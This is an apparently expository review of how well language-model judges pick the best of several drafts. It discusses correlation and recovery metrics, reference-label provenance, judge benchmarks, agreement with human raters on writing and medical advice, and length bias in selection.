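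When Claude Sonnet 4 gave two answers different marks, it was right as often as GPT-5.2. But it gave different marks to only two pairs in five, compared with three in four for GPT-5.2. The pairs GPT-5.2 separated were probably harder too, since judges tend to tie on close ones. For judges in the middle of the table, overall correlation is a poor guide to how well they pick. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation is not far below GPT-4.1 mini's, but its picks recovered only about half as much.

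Recovery can also mislead, because it depends on which candidates are in the set. The data included a fifth answer to each request, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including this answer raised the main judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge itself had not improved. It was right on 98% of the pairs that contained the unhelpful answer, and those pairs outweighed the difficult ones. A recovery figure is therefore useful only if the candidates used to measure it are about as similar to one another as those in the intended search.

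In an ordinary search, the candidate answers are very similar because one model writes them all. Landesberg's 24-prompt pilot used a single generator, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, well above the main study's 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the judge found the best answer 27% of the time, barely better than chance. The gain formula predicts a recovery of 29%, but the pilot found 2.2%. On a rough calculation, luck could shift recovery by 20 or 30 percentage points in a sample this small, so the pilot doesn't refute the formula. It is still a good reason not to read much into an overall correlation of 0.70.

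### Who made the reference scores

Whether these results apply to human readers depends on where the reference scores came from, and in the main study they almost certainly did not come from people. Landesberg describes them only as stored labels that came with the data, and one passage implies that they were human. But Landesberg and Narayan describe what appears to be the same dataset, 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts answered by the same five systems, and report that GPT-5 produced the reference scores by marking every response out of 100.

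The correlation of 0.27 therefore seems to measure how well one model reproduces another model's ranking. The argument about prompt averages and deviations is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the labels. But the recovery figures don't estimate how much better readers would find the selected answers, and the 81% share of variance doesn't describe human taste.

It is also not certain which model was the judge. Landesberg names it as GPT-5 at temperature 0, but Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller and cheaper model, and report that GPT-5 did not offer temperature 0 at the time. Other results in the later paper fit GPT-4.1 nano better. In a separate test against GPT-5.2's scores, GPT-4.1 nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, close to the main study's 0.47 and 0.27. When GPT-5 marked the answers to 40 requests in another test, it recovered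 80% of the possible gain, compared with 21% in the main study. Neither paper explains the mismatch. If the main judge was GPT-4.1 nano, its 21% recovery is weak evidence of what a strong judge can do.

Using GPT-5's labels as the reference would also affect the comparison of five judges. Part of GPT-5.2's large lead may come from its similarity to GPT-5, a closely related model. GPT-5 also marked each response only once, at temperature 1.0, so its marks contain some random variation. Most of that variation is in the differences between answers to the same request, which biases every judge's measured within-prompt correlation downward.

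Landesberg also ran smaller tests with other kinds of labels. On 512 mathematics problems, with answers marked right or wrong, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The two correlations are close because 70% of the variance in correctness lay within problems. Another test used 300 requests from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which human annotators rated the responses. The within-prompt correlation was 0.62, and the judge recovered 49.5% of the gain from choosing between two responses. This result bears most directly on quality as people judge it, and it's fairly encouraging, but it's weak evidence about choosing among eight responses.

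### Separate marks or direct comparisons

If a judge can detect differences between answers that its separate marks don't show, comparing two answers directly should reveal them. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, and direct comparison reduced the share of ties from 60% to 4%. On 3,662 pairs, the marks tied although the reference scores favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner on 98% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. It was right on 66% of the pairs with the smallest differences in reference score and 94% of those with the largest.

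If each tie counts as half a correct choice, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Landesberg reports this as an increase in recovery from 21% to 61%. Both recovery figures equal twice the accuracy, minus one, so they give every pair the same weight, however much the two answers differed in quality. The 21% here matches the best-of-4 result only by coincidence. About 500 of the pairs included the deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the test easier for both methods.

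A stricter test, in which the judge had to pick the best of four answers, gave the opposite result. The judge either marked each answer separately or compared all six pairs and counted wins. On 100 requests, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26% with separate marks and 12% with comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). On 40 requests, GPT-5 recovered 80% with separate marks and 69% with comparisons, which used about twice as many tokens.

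Landesberg concludes that comparisons help only when they are accurate enough for the task and the budget. In the earlier example of four answers, three of the six comparisons are among the answers worth 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Their results are close to coin tosses, but each counts as a full win. If the best answer loses one of its three comparisons, it may tie with a mediocre answer at two wins. Separate marks keep some information about the size of a difference, so an answer marked 90 stays ahead of answers marked 75, 75 and 70 regardless of the others' order.

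The labels may matter even more. If the reference scores are GPT-5's own marks out of 100, a method that also marks answers separately has an advantage, especially when GPT-5 is the judge. And if the stored marks in the 7,000-pair test came from GPT-4.1 nano while GPT-5 made the comparisons, some of the jump from 21% to 61% came from switching to a better model. In the stricter test, the same model used both methods, and the advantage of comparisons disappeared. This would explain why the two results differ, but it is a guess. The losses in the stricter test could also be chance, since it used 100 and 40 requests.

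In a further analysis of best-of-4 on 3,741 requests, Landesberg found a recovery of 51% with comparisons and 21% with marks. This doesn't settle the matter, because on average fewer than two of the six possible comparisons were available per request, and the same doubt about the judge applies.

Zhou and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for comparisons. Their judges chose among ten responses from one generator, and on nearly every dataset, comparing all the pairs beat marking each response from one to five. Many of the judges were too generous, and the most lenient ones routinely gave all ten responses the same high mark. The result could then be anywhere from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on which of the tied responses the software took. A five-point scale produces many ties, so comparisons helped more here than they would with a judge that uses 20 levels. Comparisons also took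 90 calls to the judge instead of ten, because Zhou and colleagues ran each pair in both orders. If the verdict changed, each response got half a point.

### Choosing among responses from one model

The benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, called JETTS, is closer to a real search than the main study by Landesberg, because every set of candidates comes from a single model. It covers ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, eight generators of similar sizes, and eight datasets in mathematics, programming and instruction following. The benchmark scores judges against the greedy response, using a measure called normalised helpfulness,

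$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{greedy}}},$$

where each $p$ is the average performance of the responses that the method selects, and $p_{\text{best}}$ belongs to a perfect judge. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge below 0 does harm, because the user could have kept the greedy response and saved the expense.

Averaged over datasets and generators, a random pick scored −0.19, the best judge (Skywork-Critic 70B) scored 0.18, and the best conventional reward model scored 0.11. Four of the ten judges scored below zero. These scores look worse than recovery figures because their baseline is tougher. If a random pick scores $h_0$ and a judge scores $h$, the judge's recovery is $(h-h_0)/(1-h_0)$. Recovery was roughly 31% for the best judge and 4% for the worst, so even the worst judge did slightly better than a random pick.

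Almost every judge helped most with instruction following, less with mathematics, and did more harm than good with code. The instruction-following result is only limited evidence that judges improve open-ended outputs, because the judges helped on just one of the two datasets in that category. That dataset, AlpacaEval, consists of general requests, and GPT-4 Turbo decides whether each response is better than its own. The judges did not help on IFEval, which consists of requests with conditions that a program can verify. They therefore did best at predicting another judge's opinion. They may have picked responses that people would like more, since developers train judges largely on general chat, or they may just share GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. The AlpacaEval results don't show which explanation is right.

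On the mathematics datasets where a program could extract the final answer, no judge reliably beat taking the most common answer among the ten, a method that isn't available for stories. Training models specifically to judge seems to have hurt on code. Llama 3.1 8B with a judging prompt roughly matched the greedy baseline across tasks, while trained judges of similar size tended to do worse than it on code. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones are much better at code, so the ranking of tasks may have changed.

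The judge's size relative to the generator's also mattered, but mainly in mathematics, where a judge with 8 billion parameters tended to worsen the results of a generator with 70 billion. In instruction following, judges helped on average at every size ratio, though this again may be due as much to AlpacaEval as to the judges.

Small judges scored nearly as well as large ones on older tests. On RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic was only about 4 percentage points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version. On JETTS, however, the small version scored 0.04 and the large one 0.18. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style or formatting.

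Suppose a strong model divides its answers into neat sections, a weak model does not, and the strong model's answer is better 80% of the time. A judge that notices only the sections gets 80% of the pairs right, but it can only guess among ten answers from the strong model, because they all have neat sections. Drafts from one model also vary less in quality, which makes the best one even harder to pick. Much of the evidence that judges agree with people comes from comparisons between different chat models, so it doesn't show that a judge can pick the best of several drafts from the same model.

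### Finding the one sound report

In a last test, the labels don't depend on human taste or a model's opinion, because the worse version of each output is the better one with a mistake added. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of deep research agents, which are AI systems that search for information over many steps and then write a report with citations. A language model took a good report, or a good record of an agent's steps, and inserted one specific flaw, such as an invented finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the flawed version had the intended flaw and the original did not.

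The judges did badly even with single pairs. When marking whole reports, the best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, gave the original a higher mark than the flawed version in 47.5% of cases. The best results on the agents' records were 45.7% for flaws in reasoning and 54.5% for flaws in tool use. Ties count as wrong, and a single flaw in a long report can easily leave the mark unchanged, so these rates should not be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. When the judges marked only the affected passage or step, they detected considerably more of the flaws.

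Wang and colleagues then asked judges to find the original among four to seven flawed versions, which is close to what best-of-N requires. Accuracy fell most for the records of the agents' steps, which are long and can contain an error anywhere, and less for the finished reports.

Some of that fall in accuracy would happen even if the judge marked every version exactly as before, because the original now has to get a higher mark than every alternative. If the comparisons were independent, a judge that is right on 80% of single pairs would pick the original over five alternatives only 33% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because the comparisons all use the same mark for the original. Accuracy is also a harsher measure than recovery, because it counts picking a version with one misplaced citation as a complete failure, although a reader might lose very little by it.

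## How closely judge scores follow human ratings of writing and advice

Search produces texts that people find better only if the judge's scores match people's ratings. Researchers have compared model judges with readers, professional writers, clinicians and crowdworkers, and agreement ranged from worse than chance to nearly perfect. Much of that variation comes from which texts the judges compared and whose ratings the researchers used.

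### Two measures of agreement

The first measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge and people prefer the same draft. Random guessing gives 50%. The writing tests below that use this measure compare drafts written for the same request, so differences between requests can't inflate the accuracy.

When people give marks instead of choosing between drafts, researchers often compute a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the marks. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. Kendall's version counts pairs. If the judge and the readers put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

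$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Kendall correlations tend to look low. A judge that orders 65% of pairs correctly has $\tau = 0.30$, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45 in the bell-curve model.

### When people disagree with each other

No judge can match people's ratings perfectly if the people don't match each other. Suppose each reader's rating is the draft's quality plus a personal deviation, and let $R_1$ be the correlation between two readers' ratings. The average of $k$ readers then has a reliability of

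$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1},$$

and a judge whose correlation with quality is $\rho$ has an expected correlation with that average of

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{R_k}.$$

This is the attenuation formula. Even a perfect judge, with $\rho = 1$, can't be expected to exceed $\sqrt{R_k}$.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example in which three experts rated the coherence of 1,600 news summaries. The correlation between two of the experts was 0.56. The average of all three therefore has a reliability of 0.79, which puts the ceiling for any judge's correlation with that average at 0.89. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, had a correlation of 0.57. Dividing 0.57 by the ceiling gives 0.64, an estimate of how well the judge tracks what the experts have in common. Measured against only one expert, the same judge would be expected to have a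 correlation of about 0.48, and a perfect judge 0.75.

A judge can fall well short of perfect even if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, a standard that defenders of judges often cite. In the example, two experts' ratings have a correlation of only 0.56 because both sets contain personal deviations. A perfect judge would have no such deviations, so its scores would have a correlation of 0.75 with either expert's ratings.

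Disagreement among readers limits pairwise accuracy too. If a share $q$ of readers prefers the more popular draft in a pair, two random readers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 58% when $q$ is 70%. So if two readers agree on 58% of pairs overall, a judge that always sides with the majority will match an individual reader at most 70% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 matched individual experts 68% of the time, close to the 70% maximum, but on only ten pairs.

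The attenuation formula treats disagreement among raters as noise, though some of it surely reflects differences in taste. If all the disagreement in the coherence example were due to taste, a judge that perfectly matched the experts' shared opinion would still correlate at only 0.75 with any one of them. Best-of-N would then miss a quarter of the gain available to that person.

Disagreement about writing can be much larger than this. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked three professional copy-editors whether each of 55 texts was "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI writing. The usual measure of agreement on such labels is Cohen's kappa,

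$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa tends to be low when one label is uncommon, but a measure less affected by this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

The editors agreed far more on which passages were bad than on how good the whole text was. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's. A judge that learned to spot the flaws they apparently agreed on could still do badly at predicting any one editor's verdict on the whole text.

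### The Writing Quality benchmark

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built the Writing Quality benchmark out of 4,729 human judgments from five existing datasets. Experts supplied the judgments in four of them, and crowd voters supplied those in the fifth, which consists of pairs of chatbot answers. The benchmark's overall score is the plain average of the five accuracies:

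| Judge | Human against AI passages | Long stories, human and AI | AI paragraphs, some edited by experts | Two human passages | Two chatbot answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| o1 (2024) | 25.8% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| o3 (2025) | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Pangram, a detector of AI text | 100.0% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
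| Small trained model (2025) | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o's average is below 50% largely because, when the experts preferred the human passage, it chose the AI one more than nine times in ten. This matters less in search than in literary criticism, because a model writes every candidate. Conversely, the detector's average is higher than o3's, even though it only estimates whether a machine wrote the text, not how good the text is.

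The column comparing two chatbot answers is the closest to an ordinary search. No judge in the table exceeds 60% there, and the model with the best average is barely above guessing. This may be partly because the crowd voters chose between answers to all sorts of requests, and probably rewarded correct or helpful answers as well as good prose.

The three language models did worse on the AI paragraphs, where each chose the experts' lower-ranked version about 60% of the time. Choosing at random would have done better, so random variation in the ratings can't explain this. The models seem to favor text with some of the habits that professional writers edit out, such as clichés and needless exposition.

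The small trained model learned from 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. It scored 72.6% on new examples from the same collection, which shows that a judge can learn this standard from little data. It scored 51.0% on the chatbot answers, where the voters had a different standard. Showing GPT-4o five examples raised its average from 40.9% to 54.3%, mostly because it chose the human text more often in pairs of human and AI text and did better on pairs of human passages.

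About half of the 23-point improvement in accuracy from GPT-4o to o3 comes from pairs of human and AI passages. When both answers came from chatbots, accuracy rose by about four points, so the overall improvement may not mean that newer judges are solving the problem.

### Reddit stories and matched pairs

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable result. Its stories come from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and both stories in a pair answer the same prompt. The winner in each pair had clearly more votes and appeared later, so it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. Winners also tended to be longer, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

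Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was the best untrained judge, with 73% accuracy. Small open models scored 56% to 60%. After training on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 78%. Training a model to write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy to 72%. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for its own trained judge and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, apparently on the same test.

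These pairs are easier to judge than those in search because different people wrote the two stories and readers had already shown a clear preference for one. Votes from many readers are also less noisy than one person's opinion, though they partly measure popularity. In the bell-curve model, 73% accuracy corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of 0.66.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, using pairs of responses meant to differ only in creativity, style and emotional force. Twenty language models wrote responses to creative requests in English and Chinese. The researchers discarded responses with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if the scores differed by at least one point, at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the lengths weren't too different. This left 1,800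 pairs.

Fourteen language models judged the pairs with an average accuracy of 53.9%. On the English pairs, o3 got 48.1%, Claude 4 Opus 61.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Doubao-1.5-Pro 68.7%. The best score was 81.8%, from a small reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding. Ying and colleagues attribute this score to the type of model, but the two other models of that type got only 57% and 63% in English, so something else must explain it.

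Accuracy also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80.0% on English poetry but 34.8% on English scripts, and 13 of the 14 judges were below 50% on the scripts. Judging by the percentages, each of these two genres had only about 25 pairs. Still, it's odd that so many judges fell on the same side of 50%, which is a reason for caution when a user wants help with a screenplay.

The most recent models to take a version of this test did no better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, ran a sample of the pairs past newer judges, showing each pair in both orders:

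| Judge | Accuracy on creative writing |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning (2025) | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 58.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (2026) | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 51.1% |

GPT-5.2 reversed its verdict on 46% of pairs when their order was swapped, so it scored 50% on those pairs. On the rest, it was right only about 55% of the time. The sample is small, so gaps of a few points between judges could be due to chance, but there is no sign that newer or generally stronger models are better judges of fiction.

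*InsightPro* (2026), by contrast, found that stronger judges agreed better with experts on research ideas. The correlation rose from 0.43 for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. Models of GPT-6 Astra's generation may also be better judges of stories, but the writing tests here only include models up to the previous generation.

### Ratings of creativity

Pairwise tests give one verdict on the whole text, so they don't show which qualities the judge recognises. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked 115 people to rate 200 very short stories on eleven qualities, each from 1 to 5. Reddit users wrote half of the stories, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. The judge, an open model from 2024 called Llama 3.3 70B, scored each quality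 in a separate call so that one score wouldn't influence the next.

On the human-written stories, the highest Kendall correlation between the judge's scores and readers' ratings was 0.31, for elaboration (richness of detail). The correlation was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. This order makes sense because surprise depends on what a reader expected, not just on what is in the text. The judge's creativity scores also seem to mostly reflect detail. They correlated most strongly with its own elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores, whereas readers' creativity ratings were closely tied to surprise, novelty and originality.

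Some of the weak agreement is due to the ratings themselves. Each story had only about 2.2 of them, and 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in English or in Italian translation. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess, the highest correlation a judge could reach with the average rating is about 0.70. The 0.23 for creativity converts to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35, and dividing that by 0.70 gives a respectable 0.5. The same correction leaves the 0.01 for surprise close to zero.

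The judge also failed on the AI-written stories, which are more relevant to search, but in a different way. It gave all 100 of them full marks for creativity, originality, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency and value. Readers gave those stories an average of 3.27 for creativity, close to the 3.16 they gave the human-written ones. Best-of-N with these scores would pick a story at random, though asking the judge to compare stories directly might have separated some of them.

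Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used more judges and more raters. Seven models, among them GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 200 short Persian literary texts, often only a sentence long, and five people rated each text. The average Spearman correlations on the model-written half, where GPT-3.5 was the author, were:

| Quality | Average correlation, seven judges |
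|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.33 |
| Creativity overall | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 |

On human-written texts, the correlation for creativity was higher, at 0.34, but for attractiveness it was again 0.07. A reader who asks for a love poem presumably cares most about the last two rows. Simple word statistics matched or beat the best judge on originality, fluency and elaboration, so a decent correlation on those qualities doesn't necessarily show that the judge understands literature.

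Judges do not always prefer AI writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored movie plots on criteria including background, logic and plot development, and gave human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and AI plots 2.02. The researchers chose the best-performing of many prompts. When they repeated evaluations three times, however, the verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time, which makes them a poor basis for choosing between two similar drafts.

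### Medical and psychological advice

Advice should be easier to judge than writing, because some of its faults are close to matters of fact. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed chatbots for care, and a panel of three judges decided whether the chatbot had given in. On 95 conversations, the panel agreed with two physicians (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94) about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (0.94), which leaves hardly any room for improvement on this question.

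The panel did worse at detecting a less obvious fault, where a chatbot evaded the patient's request by neither granting nor properly refusing it. One physician found this in five conversations and the other in ten, but the panel found it in none. The panel also counted more replies as appropriate refusals than either physician did, so it probably mistook some evasive replies for good ones.

Judges show a similar weakness when a question leaves out information that a doctor would need. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more permissive than the stricter of two independent clinicians about whether a reply showed enough uncertainty. Combining the judges didn't bring them closer to the clinicians. The sample had only 50 items, but this weakness matters for search. If one of eight replies asks what other medicines the patient takes and the rest answer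 confidently, a permissive judge may not score the careful one higher.

Judges can also be harsher than human raters. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges scored health chatbots almost a point lower on safety than clinicians did, on average. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change which reply best-of-N picks. The panel's scores were within one point of the clinicians' in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality being rated. That measure is loose, since agreement on safety was 79% despite the large average difference, and it is weak evidence that the panel ranked replies in the right order.

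Percentage agreement can also mislead when most replies have the same label. If a judge and a counsellor each call 90% of replies harmful, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found a similar gap in a test of harmful counselling, where a judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of replies but the kappas were 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 65% to 80% agreement.

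Judges did better on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a consensus of human raters and found kappas of 0.75 for a Gemini model, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for a Kimi model. The clearest of its seven criteria was whether the reply failed to refer the user to help. Embellishing a delusion was harder to define and may be the more dangerous fault. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found no clear difference in how well four judges agreed with clinicians on suicide-risk conversations.

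Judges can also overrate long technical answers that cover a lot but help little. In a case from Chen and colleagues, someone asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general software instructions, with a few sentences on the actual difficulty. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Search could make this problem worse, since some of the candidates are likely to be padded in the same way.

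Most of these medical and counselling tests check whether a judge can tell if a reply is acceptable, not whether it can find the best of eight. A judge that reliably spots replies that give in to a patient is useful as a filter, but it can't help choose among eight replies that all pass. Other studies average away the differences between replies that a judge would need to detect to pick the best one. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separates a judge's ranking from its leniency, but only after averaging each chatbot's scores over all conversations.

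### Experts and crowdworkers

All these comparisons assume a single human standard for the judge to match, which Narayanan's news summaries did not have. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles, and three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Qwen2.5-32B's ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average ratings.

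The crowdworkers largely agreed with each other, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the judge's near-zero correlations with their ratings. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The reliability of their average was 0.83, and correcting for it with the attenuation formula leaves the judge's correlations near zero. The judge wasn't at fault either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07.

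Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings and essentially none of the variation in the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts did a second round in which they could see one another's scores, which may have made their ratings more alike. Narayanan doesn't conclude that either group was right.

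A stronger judge wouldn't resolve this. As the Qwen model grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. If these correlations also held among several summaries of one article, best-of-N with the largest model would achieve about 55% of the possible gain in expert ratings and about 4% of the possible gain in crowdworker ratings.

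## Length, position and self-preference: what judge biases do to selection

A judge's bias changes which draft wins only if it treats the drafts differently. Suppose the judge gives draft $i$ the score

$$S_i = Q_i + b f_i + e_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is the draft's quality, $f_i$ is a feature that readers don't care about, $b$ is the bonus the judge gives for that feature, and $e_i$ is noise. If every draft has the same $f$, the bonus raises every score equally and the winner stays the same. If $f$ varies, best-of-N selects for the feature as well as for quality. Drafts from one generator differ in length and in where they appear in the judge's prompt, but they all have the same author. Length bias and position bias can therefore affect an ordinary search, while a plain preference for the judge's own writing cannot.

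### Longer drafts

Length bias is a preference for longer text beyond what the extra content justifies. A judge that picks the longer of two answers may be right, because the longer one may contain more useful content. To distinguish bias from sound judgment, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of altered answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better, so a fair judge would call a tie. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, so a fair judge would choose the longer.

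On the second set, all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. They differed on the first set, where the bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter:

| Judge | Length bias on expanded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

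With 50 pairs, the standard error of these scores can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter outputs could be due to chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to be due to chance.

A second kind of test compares the judge with people. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used 12,249 pairs of AI answers to scientific questions, for which researchers had chosen the better answer. It estimated the effect of length while holding the citations and the amount of unique content constant. Extra length had no clear effect on the researchers' choices, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork-Critic 70B, a model trained specifically to judge, hardly did. Adding a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias changed no more than 3% of any judge's verdicts.

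*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias more simply, as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. A judge that gets 80% of the first group right and 55% of the second has a length bias of 25 points, even though its overall accuracy may seem acceptable.

Length strongly affected judges' choices in a study of news summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs. The researchers then set a target of 10% of the article's length, used a program to count each summary's words, and had the model revise any summary that missed the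 target by more than 10%. The longer summary then won about 57% of decided pairs, and the average winner was only about one word longer than the loser, down from 13 or 14.

The drop from 74% to 57% may partly reflect differences in quality, since the models that wrote longer summaries may also have written better ones, and the revisions could change the content. The study had no human ratings to check this against. But it's hard to believe that 13 extra words improved the summaries enough to justify that many wins.

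### How much longer the winner gets

The gain formula works for length as well as for quality. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.25 with length, which is the correlation that Zarei and colleagues found between the verdict and the difference in length before they controlled it. The factor for 16 samples is 1.77, so the winner is on average

$$0.25 \times 1.77 = 0.44$$

standard deviations longer than a typical draft. If the garage stories average 600 words with a standard deviation of 60 (an assumption), the winner has about 627 words.

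This estimate may be too low. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of 0.25 means that the longer of two drafts wins only 58% of the time. A win rate of 74% corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, which would make the winner of 16 drafts 73 words longer than average. The two figures from the summary study probably disagree because a few pairs with extreme differences in length weakened the correlation. But those summaries came from four models with different habits, and drafts from a single model may vary less in length. If one model's stories have a standard deviation of only 20 words, the winner is between 9 and 24 words longer than average.

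The cost in quality is easy to work out if length and quality are unrelated. Let $\rho_0$ be the within-prompt correlation the judge would have if length had no influence on its scores, and let $r$ be the correlation of its actual scores with length. Then

$$\rho = \rho_0\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Length bias reduces the gain from search by about 3% when $r = 0.25$ and by 27% when $r = 0.68$. A mild length bias is therefore a minor problem for selection, much smaller than the ordinary inaccuracy of most judges. The loss is larger if readers dislike padding, because the search then selects for something that makes the story worse.

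### Length-controlled win rates

Benchmarks often report a model's win rate, the share of requests on which a judge prefers its answer to a baseline model's. Developers can raise this number by making a model wordier, so Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate in 2024. In its simplest form, the method fits

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma(a + c\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $c$ is the effect of length on the verdict, and $a$ is everything else that favours the model. The length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(a)$, the predicted win rate if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 65% of the time, its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, and $c$ is 0.4. Removing the effect of length lowers the win rate to about 55%.

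A user can apply the same idea to selection by subtracting a fitted amount per word from each draft's score. This can overcorrect, because readers may also prefer somewhat longer texts for good reasons. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of short written requests, in which length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judge's. The tutorial regresses the difference between the judge's score and the human score on length, which measures how much more the judge's scores rise with length than the human scores do. The excess was 0.23 points per standard deviation of length, and subtracting only that much would leave the legitimate preference in place. None of the tutorial's earlier checks of reliability and agreement had detected the bias.

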